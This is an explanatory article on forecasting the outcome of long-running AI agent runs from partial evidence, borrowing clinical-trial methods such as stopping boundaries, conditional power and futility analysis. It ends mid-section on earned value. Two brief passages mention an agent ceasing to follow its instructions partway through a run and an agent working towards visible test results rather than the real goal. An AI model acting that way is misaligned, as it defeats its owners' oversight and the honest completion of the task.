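# Judging long-running AI work before its outcomes are known

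## What it means to judge unfinished work

Judging unfinished work means estimating from partial evidence how a task will end. Doctors do this when they revise a prognosis at each visit, and project managers when they forecast a finishing date from the first few months. AI agents now raise the same problem. These are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and reading the results. An agent may work on one task for days, and the people responsible for it have to decide whether to continue, stop, trust or reward the work before they know the result. They may want to know whether the work will turn out well, or whether the agent will keep behaving as they intended.

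Suppose an agent is two days into a ten-day project to translate a program from one programming language to another. It has translated a quarter of the files, and half of the tests for those files pass. The agent's owner has spent $2,000 on computing and will spend another $8,000 if the agent works to the end. The translated program would be worth $40,000 if finished and nothing if left half-finished. The owner must decide whether to let the agent continue.

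The count of passing tests is an early reading, meaning any measurement of unfinished work that someone uses to judge its final result, or outcome. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to end. Decisions like this one rarely came up when agents either finished or got stuck within minutes, but they come up more as agents become more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reported that public models are quickly getting better at abilities that matter for AI research and development, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

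### The estimate behind a verdict

Write H for the history of the run up to time t, which is everything the owner has on record by then: files, test results, the agent's notes, money spent. Write Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for success and Y = 0 for failure. A verdict at time t is an estimate of

P(Y = 1 | H),

the probability of success given that history. An owner who glances at the tests and decides that things look fine has made such an estimate and left out the number.

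Medical statisticians work with a close relative of this quantity. de Swart, Loog and Krijthe (2025), in *A comparative study of methods for dynamic survival analysis*, compared ways of predicting dementia from patient records that grow with every visit. With T for the time at which the event happens, t for the present and u for some later date, their target is

P(T > u | T > t, H),

the chance that a patient stays free of the event until u, given the record so far and given that it has not happened yet. The condition T > t is easy to overlook. For a run on its second evening, the right comparison is with past runs that were still going on their second evening, and the ones that crashed in the first hour do not belong in it.

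The owner can't estimate the chance of success from the work's history alone. If half the tests pass on day two, that chance could be 60% or 10%, depending on what usually happens next. The owner can learn what usually happens next only from past cases that have finished or from a model of the process.

Suppose the owner has records of 50 similar projects. Ten failed before the end of day two, and 20 of the other 40 looked about like the current project at that point. Of those 20, 12 succeeded, so the current project's estimated chance of success is 12/20, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), about 11 percentage points, so the records are consistent with a chance of roughly 40% to 80%.

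Statisticians call this approach landmarking. They choose a moment, keep only the cases still open at that point, discard later measurements and fit a model to what remains. This throws away a lot of data, but de Swart and colleagues point out that complete records usually run until shortly before the event, so a model fitted to them can come to depend on final measurements that nobody has at the time of the forecast. For example, the last hour of a failed software run is full of error messages that aren't available to someone making a forecast on day two. *Last Step Matters* (2026) applies the cut to AI agents. The researchers divided each run into tenths and at each point predicted the outcome only from what had come before. This is still a little easier than judging a live run, because the owner doesn't know when the run is 20% complete.

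A process model replaces the missing cases with an assumption about how projects fail. Suppose each remaining day carries a 5% chance of an unrecoverable failure, whatever has happened so far, and the run succeeds if it avoids one. With eight days left, the chance of success is 0.95⁸, or 66%. At 10% a day, it would be 43%. The owner can make this estimate without records of finished ten-day projects, but needs a believable daily figure because the result depends heavily on it. The medical counterpart, joint modelling, describes the measurements and the event in one model. It often predicts better than landmarking if the model is right, according to de Swart and colleagues, but becomes hard to compute as the number of measurements grows.

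All of this assumes that the owner has settled what Y is, which can be hard. Bun (2026) reports that Jarred Sumner, who wrote the first version of the JavaScript toolkit Bun, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of its rewrite from the language Zig into Rust. Sumner put the work at 11 days in May 2026 and $165,000 in model fees. If Y means merging the new code into the project's main branch, the project succeeded. If Y means use in production, it also succeeded. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, inspected an installed copy of Anthropic's coding agent and found an unreleased Bun version and the names of 563 Rust source files. If Y means a stable public release, the project had not yet succeeded on 27 July. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, a sceptical review by a developer, found that there had been no release since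 12 May and that the number of open change requests from the project's bot had grown from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. A forecaster on day two of the rewrite could have been right about one of these outcomes and wrong about another.

### One reading, several decisions

Return to the ten-day project and suppose the owner accepts the estimate of 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of failure. Whether that is bad enough to act on depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let a be the cost of acting against a run that would have succeeded, b the cost of leaving alone a run that fails, and p the chance of failure. Acting costs (1 − p) × a on average and not acting costs p × b, so acting pays when

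p > a / (a + b).

Doctors use the same rule. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. That threshold implies he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

The table applies the rule to five actions the owner might take on day two. Each row compares the action with leaving the run alone. The amounts are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

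| Action on day two | Cost if the run would have succeeded (a) | Cost of not acting if the run would fail (b) | Act if the chance of failure is above | Act at 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | 32 | 8 | 80% | No |
| Intervene: an engineer reviews and corrects the work | 1 | 9 | 10% | Yes |
| Move the remaining budget to another task | 14 | 26 | 35% | Yes |
| Hold back deployment of the parts already done | 5 | 95 | 5% | Yes |
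| Withhold reward in training | 1 | 4 | 20% | Yes |

Stopping a run that would have succeeded forfeits $40,000 and saves $8,000, for a net loss of $32,000. The review costs $1,000 and is assumed to rescue one failing run in four, so reviewing a failing run is worth an average of $10,000 minus the cost of the review. The other task would bring in $18,000 after its costs, which reduces the loss from abandoning a good run and increases the loss from staying with a bad one. All these figures exclude the $2,000 already spent, because no choice can recover it. Deployment means releasing the translated files to users, where a fault could cause an expensive outage. In training, developers use reward to make a model more likely to repeat what it did, so rewarding a run that later fails strengthens the wrong habits.

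The same 40% is enough to justify a review and a delay in deployment, but far from enough to justify a stop. It does justify moving the budget, which also ends the run, because the owner then has a better use for the money. On average, leaving the run alone is worth 0.6 × 40 − 8 = 16, moving the budget is worth 18, and the review is worth 19.

The consequences of each decision also determine how precise the estimate has to be. With 12 successes in 20 past cases, the chance of failure could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Anywhere in that range, the owner should review the work, keep it from users and let it continue. Only the decision about moving the budget changes within the range, and the threshold for the decision about reward is at its edge. More past cases would be worth collecting for those two decisions, but hardly for the others.

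### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be good at judging unfinished runs in two separate ways. Discrimination is the ability to give higher risks to runs that fail than to runs that succeed. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 runs given a 40% risk of failure will fail.

Suppose four of ten runs fail, and two sets of forecasts were made on day two. The flat forecast gives every run a 40% risk of failure. It has perfect calibration, because 40% of the runs fail, but no discrimination. The low forecast gives the four failures a 4% risk each and the six successes 2% each. It separates the two groups perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because its average risk is 2.8% and 40% of the runs fail.

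The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a random failed run has a higher predicted risk than a random successful one, with ties counting half. The four failed runs and six successful ones make 24 such pairs. The low forecast ranks all 24 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. The flat forecast ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. If the low forecast had put 1% on one of the failed runs, six pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would drop to 18/24, or 0.75. The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so multiplying every risk by ten would not change it.

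An owner who reviews every run with a forecast risk above 10% would review nothing on the low forecast and miss all four failures. On the flat forecast, the same owner would review all ten runs, six of them needlessly. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* scores such results by net benefit, which is the share of all cases rightly flagged minus the share wrongly flagged times p/(1 − p), where p is now the threshold for acting. The low forecast scores 0 and the flat one scores 0.4 − 0.6 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.33. The flat forecast leads to better decisions here, but a rule of reviewing everything would do equally well. Only the low forecast is worth repairing. If the owner notices that the runs it puts at 4% always fail, relabelling them raises its net benefit to 0.4, the highest possible with four failures in ten. Relabelling can't improve the flat forecast because it gives every run the same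 risk.

The same thing happens with real predictors. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of ten-year heart disease risk that other researchers had compared on 2 million British patients. The AUROCs were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score, but the Framingham version overestimated risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would be selected for it using the Framingham version, nearly twice the 110 selected using QRISK2. Anyone choosing by AUROC would still have picked the Framingham version.

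Predictors also tend to become miscalibrated when applied to a new population. Van Calster and colleagues describe a coronary disease model, built on patients from 18 centres in Europe and America, whose predicted risks were too high and too extreme in Innsbruck. For AI agents, the new population is often runs from a new model, since an owner's finished runs come from whatever agent was in use at the time. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines this by leaving one coding agent out of the past cases and then predicting the outcomes of its runs.

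Checking calibration requires many finished projects. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases in which the predicted event happened and 200 in which it didn't for a precise calibration curve. For ten-day projects, that would take 4,000 agent-days, and the earlier cases would be out of date before there were enough. With fewer cases, they consider it defensible to check only whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall and whether they are too extreme.

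### Censoring and hazard

Some past runs never reach an outcome, because the budget runs out or somebody needs the machines. Statisticians call such a record censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event, so they know only a lower bound on when the event would happen. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains the idea with artificial joints. A joint still in place when a study closes may fail later or never, but it has lasted at least until then, and an analysis that leaves it out loses that information.

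Leaving out censored runs can also bias the estimate. If four of ten earlier runs succeeded, three failed and three ran out of budget while still working, the success rate among finished runs is 4/7, or 57%. If all ten had finished, the rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 70%. Standard methods narrow that range by assuming that runs are censored at random. An owner who stops the runs that look worst violates that assumption and never learns how many of them would have recovered.

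The hazard is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of work, given no failure so far. The 5% a day in the process model above is a hazard. Survival is the running total: the chance of having got through every stretch up to a given time. With a hazard λ(u) at each moment u, de Swart and colleagues write the chance of surviving to time t as

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du).

At a steady failure rate of 0.05 a day, the chance of a run lasting eight days without failing is exp(−0.4), or 67%, slightly above the 66% from counting in whole days. But the failure rate may change over time. If most failures come early, a run that has lasted two days is less likely to fail than a new one. If errors accumulate as the work grows, the run may be more likely to fail than when it started.

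### Where early readings go wrong

An early reading can mislead its reader in at least seven ways.

- With only a few tests or a few past cases to go on, luck alone can make a bad run look good.
- The rate of progress may change, for instance because the agent did the easy files first.
- The measure may not be the outcome, as when every test passes and users still cannot work with the program.
- A budget or a deadline cuts some runs short, and their records do not show how they would have ended.
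- Credit for finished parts may not add up to a finished whole, since nine working modules can be worthless without the tenth that connects them.
- A predictor that has merely learned which tasks are hard can look skilful and still be unable to tell which of two attempts at the same task will fail.
- The agent's conduct may change, so that an agent which kept to its instructions on day two no longer does so on day eight.

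## Interim analyses in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have worked longest on the problem of luck in early data. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a control, such as a placebo, and compare how the two groups do. Patients join over months or years, so results build up during the trial. An interim analysis is one done before all the data are in. A committee of outside experts usually reviews the results once or twice a year and advises the sponsor whether to continue.

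The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides, describes a trial testing whether the drug AZT could stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The researchers had planned for 636 mother-infant pairs. After 363 births, 13 infants in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group. The z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error, was 4.03. If AZT had no effect, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur in 5% of trials, and one this large in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

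Most interim results are less clear. A z-score of 2.2 would count as significant in a finished trial, but a committee that sees it halfway through has to decide whether to treat it as significant at that point.

### False positives from repeated looks

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two treatments that are equally good. The chance is higher if a committee tests at every meeting and stops at the first significant result. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the increase in 1969. With evenly spaced looks at the data, the chance of a false positive is 8.3% after two looks, 14.2% after five, 19.3% after ten and 24.8% after twenty, according to the table in the University of Washington slides. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) puts it at 53% after 1,000 looks. With no limit on the number of looks, it reaches 100%.

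The false positive rate grows more slowly than with separate experiments because each look includes the data from earlier looks. Two independent tests would give at least one false positive 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. When the two looks come halfway through a trial and at its end, their z-scores have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, and the rate is 8.3%. If the first look comes after 10 patients and the second after 10,000, the first look's data make up very little of the second's, and the rate is nearly 9.75%.

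A stricter threshold at each look solves the problem. Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that testing at 1.07% on each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson also argued that researchers should fix the number and timing of the looks in the trial's protocol. Few did so at the time. Pocock and colleagues surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had already analysed interim results. Of the 38 trials with information on stopping rules, 22 had none.

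### Stopping boundaries

A stopping boundary is a list of thresholds, one for each look. Pocock used the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming started with a very high threshold and lowered it in proportion to 1/√i at the i-th look. Haybittle and Peto set one strict threshold for all interim looks and a nearly ordinary one for the final look. The table gives the z-scores that each method requires in a trial with five evenly spaced looks. All three limit the chance of falsely declaring a benefit to 2.5%, as in a two-sided 5% test.

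| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.09 |
| 5 (final) | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 |

The Haybittle–Peto column uses a later version of the rule, which allows a 0.1% error at each of the four interim looks and leaves the remaining 2.1% for the final analysis. The original rule used z-score thresholds of 3 at the interim looks and 1.96 at the final analysis.

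Pocock illustrates the method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The difference between them reached the ordinary 5% significance level only at the last of five looks, when tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The z-score of 2.06 missed Pocock's threshold of 2.41, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. It would just have passed the O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 2.04, so the verdict would have depended on which threshold the researchers chose before the trial began.

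Most statisticians now prefer boundaries of the O'Brien–Fleming type, which make it hard to stop a trial on data from a few patients and require only a slightly larger sample. In an example from University of Washington slides, a trial with a single final test needs 165 patients per group. Adding three interim looks raises that to 168 with an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary and to 195 with a Pocock-type boundary. According to the slides, Pocock recommends against using the Pocock boundary. The Haybittle–Peto boundary drops suddenly at the final look, which can lead to an odd result. A z-score of 2.9 at the fourth look would not be enough to stop the trial, but if it then fell to 2.1 at the final look, the committee would declare a benefit on weaker evidence than it had just found insufficient.

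All of these boundaries require a fixed number of looks, and the first two also require even spacing. Real committees meet when they can. Lan and DeMets therefore proposed in 1983 that researchers decide in advance how fast to use up the permitted error, which statisticians call alpha. The most popular alpha spending function for a total of 2.5% is

α(t) = 2 × (1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and t is the information fraction, meaning the share of the planned data that has come in. In a trial of survival, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned.

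Suppose a trial will end after 200 deaths and the committee first meets after 58, so t = 0.29. The function allows it to spend 0.003% by then, so the threshold is 4.00. By its next meeting, after 110 deaths, it can have spent up to 0.25% in total, and the threshold is 2.81. The rest is available at the end, where the threshold is 1.97, only slightly above the usual 1.96. The committee can meet at any time, but the guarantee no longer holds if it chooses the time based on the results, for example by calling an extra meeting because the treatment seems to be doing well.

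Regulators are still settling common rules for trials of this kind. On 25 June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on guidelines, endorsed a draft guideline known as E20, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). An adaptive design lets researchers change a trial in response to interim data, following a plan made in advance. Eglovitch's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026) reports that companies generally welcomed the draft but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more fully than a conventional one. E20 was still a draft after the ICH assembly of June 2026. That meeting finalized only one guideline, an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026).

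### Looking at any time

Alpha spending needs a planned end, because without one there is no information fraction. Some comparisons have no such end. For example, a company may try two AI agents on a stream of incoming tasks and want to stop as soon as one is clearly better. One solution is to divide the permitted error into an endless series, such as 2.5% for the first look, 1.25% for the second and half the previous amount for each look after that, so that the total never exceeds 5%. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) builds plans for unbounded tests from geometric series like this one. But the allowance for each new look soon becomes tiny.

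Anytime-valid inference lets evaluators check the results after every observation. It can be understood as a bet against the claim that there is no difference. Suppose agents A and B attempt the same tasks, and we count only the tasks that exactly one of them completes. The stake starts at 1. Each win for A multiplies it by 1.4, and each win for B multiplies it by 0.6. If the agents are equally good, each counted task is a fair coin toss and the average multiplier is 1, so the bet makes no money on average, however long it runs. The stake is an e-value, a quantity whose average is at most 1 when there is no difference.

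The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a fair bet that starts at 1 and can't go below zero has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore check the stake after every task, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and keep the chance of wrongly declaring A better at 5% or less. With 13 wins for A and 3 for B, the stake is 1.4¹³ × 0.6³ = 17.1. One more win for A takes it to 24.0 and ends the comparison. An ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 17 such tasks would give p = 0.006 for the same record, so being able to stop at any time requires stronger evidence. If A really wins 70% of such tasks, the stake reaches 20 after about 36 of them on average.

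The same idea can also be used to estimate the win rate. Running a bet against every possible rate and keeping the rates not yet rejected produces a confidence sequence, an interval that is updated after each task. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the sequence contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives that assurance only for a single time chosen in advance.

Robotics researchers have begun to use sequential tests to compare AI systems, since every trial on a physical robot takes time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) presents a test that compares the success rates of two robot control policies and lets researchers stop running trials once the difference is clear.

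### Conditional power and futility

A committee may also want to stop a trial because success looks too unlikely, which statisticians call stopping for futility. Sometimes a trial can no longer answer its question. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of blood thinners for outpatients with COVID-19 that expected 4% to 8% of the control group to die or suffer a serious complication. Only five of the 558 patients who had started treatment did. The investigators stopped the trial because no realistic number of further patients would have shown a difference between the treatments. A comparison of two AI agents has the same problem if both complete almost every task.

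More often the trial can answer its question, and the early answer is disappointing. Conditional power is the chance that the trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the true effect. The calculation is easiest with a rescaled z-score called the B-value:

B(t) = Z(t) × √t.

The B-value behaves like a running total. At the end of the trial t = 1, so B(1) is the final z-score. What the remaining patients will add is independent of what the earlier ones contributed. Let θ be the final z-score that the trial would reach on average if the assumed effect were true. The remaining patients then add θ(1 − t) on average, with a variance of 1 − t. The final z-score therefore has a normal distribution with mean B(t) + θ(1 − t) and standard deviation √(1 − t). The chance that it exceeds 1.96 is

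Φ((B(t) + θ(1 − t) − 1.96)/√(1 − t)).

For example, a trial that is half complete with a z-score of 1 has B = 1 × √0.5 = 0.71. The researchers designed it to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they hoped for, which requires θ = 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24. If the remaining patients show that effect, they are expected to add 1.62, for a final z-score of 2.33. If they only continue the current trend, they are expected to add another 0.71, for a final z-score of 1.41.

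| Assumption about the second half | θ | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment has no effect | 0 | 4% |
| The current trend continues | 1.41 | 22% |
| The planned effect is real | 3.24 | 70% |

The data are the same in every row. Many committees consider stopping when conditional power falls below 20%, and this trial could be above or below that threshold. *Conditional power and friends* points out that the true conditional power can only be estimated, because nobody knows the true effect.

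The current trend is very unstable early in a trial, although it looks more objective because it comes from the trial's own data. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend using the planned effect for the main calculation. They considered a trial with 90% power whose committee checks the data six times and stops whenever conditional power under the current trend is below 20%. An effective treatment then fails 30.6% of the time, compared with 10% without monitoring. If the committee calculates conditional power under the planned effect instead, the same 20% rule raises the failure rate to at most 12.5%, even with continuous monitoring.

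Calculating conditional power under the planned effect makes it harder to stop a trial of an ineffective treatment. *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* found that conditional power in such trials took longer to fall to a 10% futility threshold under the planned effect than under the current trend. Under the current trend, it could reach the threshold when 20% to 30% of the trial was complete. In the first 20% of a trial, however, conditional power under the current trend fluctuated widely, even for treatments that worked as well as planned.

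Researchers who stop a trial for futility often don't report the assumption about future data on which their decision depended. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that in two-thirds of the studies it examined, researchers claimed futility without giving statistical details. Eleven studies reported a value for conditional power, and only two of those included the assumption behind it.

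Predictive power averages conditional power over a range of effects instead of assuming a single one. Researchers start with a prior distribution, which describes what they believed about θ beforehand, and update it with the interim data to weight that average. In the example above, a flat prior, which favours no value of θ, gives a predictive power of 29%. A prior centred on the planned effect with a standard deviation of 1 gives 53%, and one centred on no effect with the same standard deviation gives 11%. The choice of prior still matters a lot, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

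Reverse conditional power needs no assumption about the effect. It asks how often a trial that ends up barely significant would have looked this bad or worse at the same point. The formula is

Φ((B(t) − 1.96t)/√(t(1 − t))).

In the example this is also 29%, because the formula is the same as for predictive power with a flat prior. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues consider stopping when the value is 2.5% or lower. With six looks, that rule raises the failure rate of a trial with 90% power from 10% to only 11.2%.

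### Two reversals after futility stops

LUME-Lung 2 tested the drug nintedanib, added to chemotherapy, in patients with lung cancer. Its researchers planned to do the final analysis after 713 patients had died or had their cancer grow. In March 2011, after 346 such events, the estimated chance of a statistically significant final result if the current trend continued (the conditional power) was 10.3%. This was below the agreed threshold of 20%, and the monitoring board recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. When the researchers analysed the data in July 2012, they found that nintedanib had reduced the rate of death or cancer growth by 17% (hazard ratio 0.83, p = 0.0435).

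Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power at the interim analysis would have been 62% under the planned effect. The board relied on the doctors' own assessments of whether the cancer had grown, while the final analysis used a central review. In a later reanalysis at seven points, conditional power was under 20% only at the time of the actual decision, so the board had looked at an unlucky moment. But the final result was only just significant, so it does not prove that the drug works well.

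The two trials of aducanumab had far greater consequences. Biogen and Eisai designed EMERGE and ENGAGE to the same plan, each with about 1,640 patients who had early Alzheimer's disease. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months, and the outcome was a clinical score of memory and daily functioning. The companies planned to stop for futility if conditional power was below 20% in both trials. For the interim analysis, they used data collected up to 26 December 2018 from the 1,748 patients who had been enrolled long enough to complete the 18 months. On 21 March 2019, they announced that they were ending both trials.

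More patients had reached 18 months by October 2019, when Biogen reported that the fuller data looked different. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues (2022) published the final results in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, the high-dose group declined 2% more than the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

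The futility rule projected each trial's remaining results from the pooled results of both. That is reasonable for two trials of the same drug with the same design, but it fails if the trials' results diverge. Suppose two trials are half complete, one with a z-score of 1.2 and the other with −0.8. The better trial has a conditional power of 35% if its own trend continues, but only 9% if its remaining results follow the average of the two trials. With a threshold of 20%, it would continue under the first assumption but stop under the second.

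Biogen attributed the difference in results to a 2017 protocol change that raised the dose for many patients. Patients joined EMERGE somewhat later, so more of them received the full dose for long enough. Critics replied that this explanation came after the results were known, and that one success and one failure in two matching trials is weak evidence. In November 2020 the US drug regulator's advisers voted ten to none, with one uncertain, against accepting EMERGE as primary evidence that the drug works. The regulator nevertheless approved aducanumab in June 2021 because the drug removes amyloid plaques from the brain, an early measure used in place of the clinical outcome. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would discontinue the drug. The dispute was left unresolved because the trials stopped before collecting all the data that could have settled it.

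### Why trials stopped for benefit look too good

Trials that stop early for success overestimate the treatment effect on average, because a trial is more likely to cross the boundary early when chance has inflated its results. This bias arises even if the committee follows the boundary exactly.

Suppose 100 trials test a treatment that works exactly as planned, and each has one interim look at the halfway point with an O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 2.80. About 31 will stop there, with estimates that average 50% above the true effect. The other 69 will continue to the end, and their final estimates will average 11% too low because their first-half results were, by chance, below average.

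*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) estimated the bias by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials of the same 63 questions. Relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones. If completed trials of a drug put the relative risk at 0.80, a typical stopped trial would put it at 0.57. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit. The gap was widest when the stopped trial had recorded fewer than 500 events, and having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference.

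Several statisticians, including Goodman, Berry and Wittes, and Freidlin and Korn, argued that this kind of comparison is itself biased. The treatment has the same effect in all 100 trials above, yet the stopped trials report an effect 69% larger than the completed ones, because removing the lucky trials leaves trials that were unlucky on average. Schou and Marschner (2013) also found, in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping*, that leaving stopped trials out of a combined analysis underestimates the effect, and that including them gives almost no bias. In the example, a trial that stopped halfway has half the data, so it gets half the weight. The weighted average is then (31 × 0.5 × 1.50 + 69 × 0.89)/(31 × 0.5 + 69), which is 1.00 times the true effect.

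The critics are right that 0.71 does not measure the bias from early stopping. But doctors often have to act on one stopped trial before anyone has run others, and the effect reported by such a trial does tend to be too large. A sensible reader would assume the true effect is smaller, especially when the result rests on few events.

The British trial MRC AML12 compared four courses of chemotherapy with five in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Wheatley and Clayton (2003), in *Be skeptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects*, report that an early analysis showed a 53% reduction in the odds of death with the fifth course (p = 0.003). Few people would expect one more course of similar treatment to halve the number of deaths, and the monitoring committee considered the effect too large to be plausible, so it let the trial continue. As more patients joined and follow-up lengthened,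 the benefit disappeared, and the final results slightly favoured four courses.

A p-value of 0.003 corresponds to a z-score of 2.97, which is well past Pocock's threshold for five looks but just short of the Haybittle–Peto threshold of 3.09. The effect and its p-value together imply that the analysis included only about 60 deaths.

To quantify the committee's doubts, suppose that before the trial it was 95% sure that a fifth course would multiply the odds of death by between 0.68 and 1.48. Combining that belief with the interim data gives an odds ratio of about 0.75, a 25% reduction compared with 53% in the raw data. The 95% range is 0.55 to 1.02, which still includes 1, meaning no effect. A committee more open to a large effect beforehand would have reached an estimate closer to 53% and might have stopped the trial.

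### Effects that arrive late

All the calculations so far assume that the effect stays the same throughout, but some treatments take time to work. Nivolumab, a cancer drug, helps the patient's immune system attack the tumour, whereas chemotherapy kills dividing cells directly. *Nivolumab versus Docetaxel in Advanced Nonsquamous Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* (Borghaei et al., 2015) compared nivolumab with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel in 582 patients.

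In the first three months, 59 of the 292 patients assigned to nivolumab died, against 44 of the 290 assigned to docetaxel. The pattern reversed among patients who survived those three months. By the time of the main analysis, 131 of these 233 patients in the nivolumab group had died, compared with 179 of 246 in the docetaxel group. The survival curves, which plot the share of patients still alive over time, had crossed. After a year, 51% of the nivolumab group were alive, against 39% of the docetaxel group, and the hazard ratio for the whole trial was 0.73 in favour of nivolumab.

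A committee that saw only the deaths from the first three months would have had 103 of the 442 planned for the final analysis, so t = 0.23. The z-score would have been roughly (44 − 59)/√103, or −1.5. Conditional power would have been practically zero under the current trend and 41% under the planned effect (θ = 3.24). The planned effect gives the better answer here, but for the wrong reason, since it assumes that nivolumab helps equally from the first day and that the early deaths were bad luck. Adding more patients but following them all for only three months would have made the committee more certain of the wrong conclusion.

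The usual precaution is to schedule the first futility analysis for after the effect should have appeared. To do that, trial designers need some idea of how the treatment works and how long it takes, which they cannot get from the interim data.

### From patients to agents

A comparison of two AI agents over many tasks can closely follow the design of a trial, with tasks in place of patients. The evaluator can assign tasks to the agents at random, or give both agents a fresh copy of each task, and can keep both model versions fixed until the comparison ends. Stopping boundaries, e-values and conditional power then apply with little change. The tasks should be in random order, because if the easy ones come first, an early analysis could miss an advantage that appears only on hard ones, much as the benefit of nivolumab did not show in the first three months. An evaluator who stops as soon as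 a new agent has a significant lead should expect the lead to shrink on further tasks.

A single long run has much less in common with a trial. In the ten-day translation project described earlier, no second agent translates the same files, so a low pass rate could reflect a weak agent or difficult files. The treatment isn't fixed either, since the agent may change its approach, the owner may correct it, and the provider may update the model. The agent can also see its test results and start working towards them, whereas Pocock advised keeping interim results partly secret because they influence how investigators behave.

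The run has many tests but only one outcome, and the tests are not independent. If the results of any two tests have a correlation of 0.2, then 100 tests provide only as much information about the pass rate as about five independent ones (100/(1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8). The conditional power formula would treat them as 100 independent tests and give an answer that is far too confident.

Checking a run repeatedly can increase the chance of stopping a good one by mistake. Suppose the owner checks every day for ten days and stops the run if a warning sign appears, and the sign appears by mistake in 5% of checks on good runs. The owner will stop 5% of good runs if the mistakes always fall on the same runs, but about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if they are independent from day to day. The owner can estimate where the actual rate falls between these limits by applying the rule to the daily records of finished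 runs.

The decision can also depend on what the owner assumes about the remaining work. Suppose, as in the half-finished trial, that the owner estimates a 22% chance of success if the current pace continues and a 70% chance if the original plan was right. The chance of failure is then 78% or 30%, and neither is above the 80% that would justify simply stopping the run. But moving the budget to another task is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 35%, which is true under the first assumption and false under the second.

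## Projecting the finish from the rate so far

The owner of a single run has no control group but knows the pace so far, and can use it to make a run-rate projection. If a share f of the work took time t, the projected time for all of it is t/f. Two days into the ten-day translation project, the agent has translated a quarter of the files, so at the same pace it will finish them all eight days after it started.

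The projection assumes that the remaining files are about as hard as the finished ones, that the agent will stay about as productive, and that finished files won't need more work. The owner also needs to know how much work there is in total, which is easy to count when the agent is translating an existing program and much harder when it is writing a new one.

### Earned value

Project managers do the same calculation in money. They assign each piece of work its planned cost and count that amount as earned value once the piece is finished. The cost performance index is the earned value divided by what the work actually cost, and

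estimated final cost = budget ÷ cost performance index.

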